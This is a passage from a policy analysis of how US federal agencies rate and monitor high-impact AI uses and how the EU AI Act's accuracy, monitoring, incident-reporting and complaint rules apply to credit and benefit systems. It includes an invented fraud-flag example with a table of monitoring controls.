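An agency can also avoid a high rating by never looking for risky uses. The Small Business Administration (SBA) listed no high-impact uses in April. In September its inspector general reported that the agency had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of categories presumed to be high-impact supports that view.

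The Small Business Administration (SBA) accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to set up a process for finding high-impact uses. GAO, Congress's audit office, had already found that SBA published its first inventory only in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020 (GAO 2026). Officials blamed missing records and staff turnover.

These audits succeeded where the inventory alone could not, because auditors could question managers about systems that the agency had not disclosed.

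### Does human review justify a lower rating?

OMB presumes that using AI to screen job applicants is high-impact. But the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies in its August 2026 memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that using AI to help evaluate applicants usually isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM reasons that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and logic behind it before adopting it. In that case, OPM says, the official's review supplies the justification for the decision.

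The argument is plausible for applicants whose files an official reads. But suppose 500 people apply, an AI system scores them and an official carefully reviews only the 50 with the highest scores. The official may have independent reasons for choosing among those 50, but the other 450 lose their chance because of the score alone. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can greatly affect the outcome by summarising candidates and making recommendations about them, yet still escape the minimum safeguards.

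Staff may also lack the time for independent review, according to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). If an agency rates a system as low-risk because staff check every output, and then loses half those staff, the reason for the rating no longer holds, even though the software has not changed.

### Intake inside private companies

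Federal inventories let outsiders see when an agency changes a rating. M-25-21 covers only agencies, so it does not give the public similar information about companies. If a company publishes its intake form, readers can see the questions, but they would also need completed assessments, the resulting ratings and later performance figures to tell whether the answers affect monitoring.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that assessors come from outside the team that builds and runs a system, because people who assess their own work have a conflict of interest. The method assigns responsibilities for each stage, from the first proposal to monitoring. Assessors then interview everyone involved, including users and affected communities, and compare the system with a table of good practices.

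The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large, unnamed private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They also interviewed six experts. They report that they found problems specific to each system using the method, but they call this early evidence and do not show that better assessments lead to better outcomes. Outsiders can't check the firm's intake process because the firm is anonymous.

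### From intake answers to controls: an illustration

The following example is invented. A US benefit agency wants to use the fraud flag described at the start of this report on 10,000 claims a month. It catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The agency's reviewers record these answers:

| Intake question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a flagged claimant? | Her payments stop until a caseworker reviews the claim | Limit the wait |
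| What did the testers assume? | A fraud rate of 10%, at which 64% of flags are right | Check a sample of flags and track how many there are |
| Who was rare in the test? | Self-employed people, who are 10% of claimants | Run a silent trial, then check their flags separately |
| Who makes the final decision? | A caseworker who can see the flag | Test whether caseworkers reject wrong flags |
| Do they have enough time? | Yes, with eight full-time caseworkers | Reassess if the number falls |
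| How can a claimant object? | By appeal, or through a short form linked in the letter | Record the cause of each successful appeal and analyse the forms together |

The reviewers rate the use as high-impact for two reasons. OMB presumes that using AI to detect benefit fraud is high-impact, and the flag is a principal basis for suspending payments because it stops them before any human has looked at the claim.

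At a 10% fraud rate, the system flags 1,250 claims a month. If each review takes 57 minutes, as housing benefit reviews did in Britain, reviewing them all would take about 1,190 hours a month, or eight people working 150 hours each.

For three months the agency runs the system on self-employed people's claims without acting on the flags. Staff check 150 of those flags to see whether the 64% holds for this group. If it does, the agency launches the system with these controls:

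| Measure | Baseline | Frequency | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags in a random sample of 100 | 64 | Monthly | Below 50 | Head of benefit reviews | Stop suspending payments because of a flag alone |
| Correct flags in a sample of 40 from self-employed people | 26 | Monthly | Below 18 | Head of benefit reviews | Stop using flags for this group until staff find the cause |
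| Share of claims flagged | 12.5% | Weekly | Below 10% or above 15% | Data analyst | Check the data and re-estimate the fraud rate |
| Made-up honest claims that caseworkers clear, out of 30 | 28 or 29 | Monthly | Below 26 | Training manager | Hide the flag until the caseworker has reached a view |
| Flagged claimants who wait more than ten working days | 2% | Weekly | Above 5% | Operations manager | Restart their payments |
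| Successful appeals with the same cause | 0 | Monthly | 3 | Appeals manager | Suspend the faulty step and recheck everyone it affected |
| Each group's share of reports through the short form | Its share of claimants | With each report | The limit of the sequential test | Data analyst | Review a random sample of the group's flags |

The controls work at different speeds. If the fraud rate fell to 2%, the share of claims flagged would drop to 6.5%, and the analyst would get an alarm within a week. The monthly sample would then confirm that most flags were now wrong. If a rule change made many flags wrong without changing their number, only the sample, the appeals and the short form could reveal it.

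The sample of self-employed people is small, so it can miss a problem. If only 40% of their flags were right, the control would raise an alarm in about 69% of months and would have about a 10% chance of missing the fault two months in a row. A larger sample would reveal problems sooner but cost more.

The made-up claims test whether officials exercise independent judgment, as OPM's argument assumes. Each month, staff insert 30 claims that they know to be honest and mark them as flagged. The control raises an alarm if caseworkers clear fewer than 26. If caseworkers normally clear 95% of such claims, a false alarm would occur about once in five years. If they began to defer to the flag and cleared only 80%, the control would raise an alarm in about three months out of four.

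None of these controls measures how much fraud the system misses. At a 10% fraud rate, 200 of the 8,750 unflagged claims are fraudulent, and checking enough unflagged claims every month to measure this would be expensive. The reviewers follow NIST's advice and record this gap and the reason for it. They also arrange a random check of 400 unflagged claims once a year, which should find about nine fraudulent ones.

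### Should monitoring effort follow the rating?

The two sample checks alone take about 133 hours a month, at 57 minutes for each of 140 claims. An agency with 450 AI uses, about as many as HHS has, would need 400 full-time staff to run the same checks on each one. Most of that time would go to tools such as document search, whose errors rarely hurt anyone. This is the best argument for deciding early which systems deserve attention. Caution can also do harm by delaying useful tools. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies were being "overly cautious" about high-impact rules.

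Even critics who accept that argument can object that the agency that wants to use a system also rates it. A high rating brings seven required practices and the threat of having the system terminated, while a low rating in a category presumed to be high needs only a written explanation. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained to FedScoop that agencies don't publish their full analyses, so outsiders can't check them. The inventories can't prove that agencies lowered ratings to save work, but the rules give them a reason to, and more of the published changes lowered a rating than raised one.

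M-25-21 also makes the difference in duties between the two ratings too large. Suppose the agency in the example used flags only to decide which claims staff review first, and kept paying everyone in the meantime. An official might reasonably rate that use as not high-impact, and all seven duties would no longer apply. The system would still flag 450 honest people a month. If a new manager later began suspending payments when a claim was flagged, nobody would have a baseline for checking whether the flags had become less reliable.

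A few inexpensive controls for every system would reduce this problem. Even a system rated low-risk can have a named owner, its test results on file, a dated log of changes, an address for complaints and a date for the next review. Agencies could reserve samples, made-up cases and statistical tests for systems that can do serious harm.

### What should trigger a reassessment

OMB's main trigger for reassessment is a "significant modification", meaning an update to the system, or to the conditions or context in which it is used, that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Using the system for a new purpose counts. However, the duty to plan for reassessment is part of the impact assessment, which OMB requires only for high-impact uses. A chief AI officer may raise a low rating at any time but does not have to review it on a schedule, so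 the rule is weakest for a minor tool that gradually becomes important.

Drift may not count as a modification either, since nobody updates anything when fraud becomes rarer. OMB requires monitoring that can detect changes in the data and context, but it doesn't say that such a change reopens the rating. An agency can close these gaps by listing its own triggers at intake:

- The agency applies the system to new people or a new kind of decision, or starts to act on outputs that used to be advisory.
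- The supplier changes the model.
- The agency loses reviewers, or caseworkers begin to clear fewer of the made-up honest claims.
- Monitoring disproves an assumption in the assessment, such as the 10% fraud rate.
- Several appeals or reports point to the same cause.
- A pilot reaches its end date or its maximum number of people.
- A year has passed since the last review.

Event-based triggers work only if someone notices the event, so the list also needs a date. In its *AI Inventory* (2025), the Department of Justice promised to re-evaluate ratings "on a rolling basis", but without a date for each system, outsiders can't tell whether a review is late. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* later reported that the FBI, part of the department, had not completed impact assessments for its nine high-impact AI uses, which included facial recognition.

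A proposal to lower a rating should also be a trigger. The old assessment should stay on file, and a reviewer outside the team should agree to the change before any safeguard ends. An inspector general could also re-rate a random sample of low-rated systems, much as a benefit office checks claims that its system did not flag. If the sample had 59 systems and all their low ratings were correct, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the agency's low ratings were wrong. The sample would have to come from a complete list, so at an agency like SBA the inspector would first need to find the systems missing from the inventory.

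## European Union rules on monitoring and complaints, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, covers both government agencies and companies, and its text includes the main list of high-risk uses. US federal agencies, by contrast, rate their own uses of AI under rules that do not cover companies. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare the system's accuracy and keep checking its performance in use. People can complain to an authority if they think someone has broken the rules. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed many of these duties until December 2027 or later for most systems.

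Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a bank (the deployer) a model that scores loan applicants, and the bank refuses a woman a loan because of her score.

### Why the credit model is high-risk

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, along with software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Annex III of the Act sets out these uses and also includes systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

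A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so the credit model can't qualify. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The original Act also required a short public summary of those reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed that requirement, although authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to check a claimed exemption.

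### Accuracy in the instructions for use

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, which gives a deployer such as a bank a written baseline.

The Act does not set a minimum, choose the measure or define how large a fall would breach the duty of consistency. Suppose the company tested its model on 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom would default. A year after launch, the model refuses more applicants who would have repaid:

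| | In testing | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 500 |
| – refused | 300 | 300 |
| Applicants who would repay | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| – refused | 475 | 760 |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 93.3% | 90.4% |

Overall accuracy has fallen by less than three percentage points, but the share of creditworthy applicants the model refuses has risen from 5% to 8%, so it now wrongly refuses 60% more people. The change would look minor if the company had declared only that its model was 93% accurate, and more serious if it had declared the share of creditworthy applicants refused. Accuracy of 93% is also lower than the 95% a bank would achieve by approving everyone.

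The bank cannot observe the 760 directly, but it could estimate the number by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and counting how many repay. The Act does not require this, and the bank would lose money on some of the loans.

Technical standards should eventually define "appropriate" more precisely. The EU cited their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

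### What the company and the bank must monitor

Article 72 gives the provider the main monitoring duty. The provider must collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its life and use them to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. These include consistent accuracy under Article 15, so the duty connects the model's performance in use with its test results. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the model's technical documentation.

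The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Like Canada's directive and the US federal rules, the Act lets the organisation set the frequency, sample size and alarm threshold. A company could plan to review defaults once a year and act if accuracy fell by ten points, and an authority that thought this too lax could not cite a figure in the Act against it.

Article 26 requires the bank to follow the instructions, use them to monitor the model and, where relevant, pass information to the company. If the bank has reason to think the model endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the company and the authority and suspend use of the model. But a bank satisfies the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, so the Act may change little about how banks check their models.

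The company can't see which borrowers default, so it needs the bank's help. The words "where relevant" allow a bank to send very little, so the contract should specify which outcomes the bank will share and how often.

Deployers must also keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. This is too short for credit scoring, because loans take much longer to default, and a lender that deleted its logs after six months could no longer compare the score with the outcome. Banks keep these logs under financial record-keeping rules, which may require longer retention, but other deployers whose outcomes take a long time to appear may be subject only to the Act's minimum.

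### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life or health insurance. The bank must describe:

- how, how long and how often it will use the model
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
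- how humans will oversee it
- what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements

The last item is the closest the Act comes to requiring a feedback channel. It requires the bank to plan for complaints before any arrive, and the bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. But the Act does not set a deadline for answering complaints or require the person who handles them to have the power to change a decision. It also doesn't require the bank to analyse complaints together or send them to the company. A bank could complete the section by describing an email address that nobody reads regularly.

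On November 16, 2026, the European Commission published a draft form for fundamental rights impact assessments. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the form follows the structure of Article 27, and deployers will have to use the final version. The Commission is taking comments until January 15, 2027, and has asked deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials could show whether the answers about complaints are specific enough for an authority to check. For example, the form could require a bank to state who can reverse a refusal, how quickly, and how many complaints about the same fault would lead it to stop using the model.

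A deployer must update its assessment when any of its elements changes or goes out of date. The Act sets no fixed review date, so updates also depend on someone noticing the change.

### Which failures count as serious incidents

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authority in the country where they occurred. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. The deadlines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

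| Harm | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", which harms people's shared interests in several EU countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must report before these deadlines if it has already established a likely link between the system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the problem, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The company in the example could not retrain its model without first telling the authority. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

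The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would treat a system as malfunctioning if it does not achieve the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation, for example because its accuracy has dropped significantly. The figure from development would therefore become the standard for judging later failures. This gives providers a reason to declare a cautious figure, since a higher one would expose them to more findings of malfunction.

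A malfunction has to be reported only if it causes one of the listed harms. For a refused loan, the relevant harm is usually a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission wants reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", meaning rights protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples include a credit system that excludes people who have names from a certain region or live in certain neighbourhoods.

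In the earlier example, the model wrongly refuses 285 more people per 10,000 than it did in testing. The company probably has to report this if most of them live in districts with large ethnic minorities, but probably doesn't if they are spread evenly across the population, even though the same number of people are wrongly refused. The draft is less clear about a single error. It gives a wrong credit score that leads to a refusal as an example of indirect harm, but one such refusal would not meet the test of scale. The Commission reads the rule narrowly because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action.

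Noticing the pattern of refusals requires comparing groups, and EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The 2026 amendments allow providers and deployers to use such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards, but they do not require the bank to make this comparison. A provider that never compares groups may never become "aware" of the incident, so the 15-day reporting period would not begin. The main protection against this is the Article 72 duty to actively collect performance data, which is another reason the contents of the monitoring plan matter.

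A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the Commission would interpret as within 24 hours. It must also tell the authority. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other laws, which may include banks that build their own credit models, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The same limit applies to medical devices. If a hospital model that is legally a medical device misses a patient's sepsis and she dies, the report belongs under the medical device rules, so an analyst who searched only AI Act reports would not find it.

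The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that industry had broadly criticised the Act's definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The draft clarifies some of these terms, but it still sets no number for "large scale", and several of its lists of examples end in blanks for the Commission to fill in later.

The Commission was due to issue the guidance by August 2, 2025. Instead, it announced the draft in a notice dated September 26, *AI Act* (2025), and asked for comments by November 7. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published it by early December 2026. Providers can use the draft to prepare, but the Commission may still change the 24-hour rule or the test of scale.

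### What the refused applicant can do

The Act gives the woman two rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. She does not have to be a customer of the bank or prove harm. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

The authority must take her complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. The Act does not entitle her to an investigation or to an answer by a certain date. Her complaint also has to concern a breach of the Act, and a wrong decision does not necessarily breach it. If the company declared that its model refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants, and she is one of them, the model may be working as declared.

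Some complaints go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for certain systems. Since the 2026 amendments, it alone supervises most systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It may investigate after a complaint, but doesn't have to. If a national authority asks it to act, it must say within four months whether it will and explain any refusal, but no such deadline applies to complaints from individuals.

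Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer, such as a bank, bases a decision about them on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A patient whose doctor relied on a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device does not have this right.

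If the bank explains that an unpaid debt lowered her score, and the debt belongs to someone else, she knows what to dispute and can ask for a correction under data protection law. But neither article entitles her to a new decision, compensation or a human review, and neither requires the company to check whether the same mistake affected other applicants.

Other EU laws fill part of this gap. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to let people request a human review from a lender if their creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing. This is closer to an appeal, but the reviewer can still reach the same decision. Approved consumer organisations can also go to court on behalf of many people over breaches of the AI Act. The provisions allowing this have applied since July 27, 2026, but most of the duties that a badly monitored credit model would breach do not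 yet apply.

The Act offers much less help when a chatbot makes a false statement about someone. General conversation is not on the high-risk list, so the accuracy and monitoring rules do not apply to it, and a data protection complaint is usually more relevant.

### When the rules apply

The amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and Articles 15, 26 and 27. These sections now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

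Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86 are in a different chapter and have no start dates of their own. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 still holds for such provisions. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* therefore records the monitoring and incident duties as applicable to providers since that day.

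Three of the four articles seem to cover almost nothing in practice yet, because Articles 72, 73 and 86 concern high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts the operators of systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start, including every credit model in use today, unless the design changes significantly after the rules start.

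A bank or provider could point to the wording of Article 111, under which the whole regulation, not only the postponed sections, applies to such systems only after a significant change. This seems a stronger reading than the opposing one, which is that lawmakers named the sections they wanted to postpone and left these articles out. A court or the Commission could decide otherwise.

| Article | Date in the law | Credit model launched from December 2, 2027 | Credit model launched earlier |
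|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 26 and 27 (accuracy, deployer's duties, impact assessment) | December 2, 2027 | From launch | Only after a significant design change |
| 72, 73 and 86 (provider's monitoring, incidents, explanation) | August 2, 2026 | From launch | Probably only after a significant design change |
| 85 (complaints) | August 2, 2026 | Any breach of a rule that applies | Any breach of a rule that applies |

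Article 85 is not limited to high-risk systems, so people can already use it to complain about banned practices such as social scoring. But a person who complained that a credit model had become less accurate would currently have no rule to cite.

The exemption for older systems may last a long time. Under the regulation, it covers a type and model of system, so if the company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to other banks for years. Drift doesn't end the exemption, because the design stays the same even when the applicants change. But substantially rebuilding the model to correct drift could bring it under the full rules, which gives providers a reason to leave an outdated model alone. Private banks' models have no final deadline, but older systems intended for public authorities, such as benefit models, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if nobody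 changes them.

### A flexible plan or a fixed form

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of required contents, by February 2, 2026. The amendments replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. Steptoe, a law firm, says that providers of high-risk systems must still have a monitoring system and a plan.

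The EU argued that it should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers could now design monitoring to suit their own organisation. There is a good case for this, because a credit company waits up to two years for outcomes, a hospital's treatments change the outcomes it measures, and a company that sells exam-scoring software can have a teacher mark a sample the same week. A single form might lead all three to report whatever is easy to report, such as overall accuracy, which did not show most of the damage in the credit example. Small companies would also spend time filling in fields irrelevant to their product.

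Consumer advocates have reason to worry about how providers will use this freedom. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act. Without a common form, an authority that receives plans from 50 credit companies may be unable to tell which of them check for wrongful refusals. A provider can choose a measure on which its system looks good, and a person who was refused a loan can't show that the plan omitted something required. The timing makes this worse. Under the original schedule, providers would have received the template six months before the main rules applied. They will now receive the guidance only three months before, if the Commission publishes it on time.

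Monitoring methods need to vary between systems much more than the questions a plan should answer. Any provider can state which accuracy figures it declared, how and when it will measure them in use, how large a drop will make it act, and how complaints to deployers will reach it. The Commission could build its voluntary template around those questions and leave the statistics to the provider. National authorities could then ask for the same answers from providers that choose their own format, since the plan is part of the documentation those authorities can already inspect.
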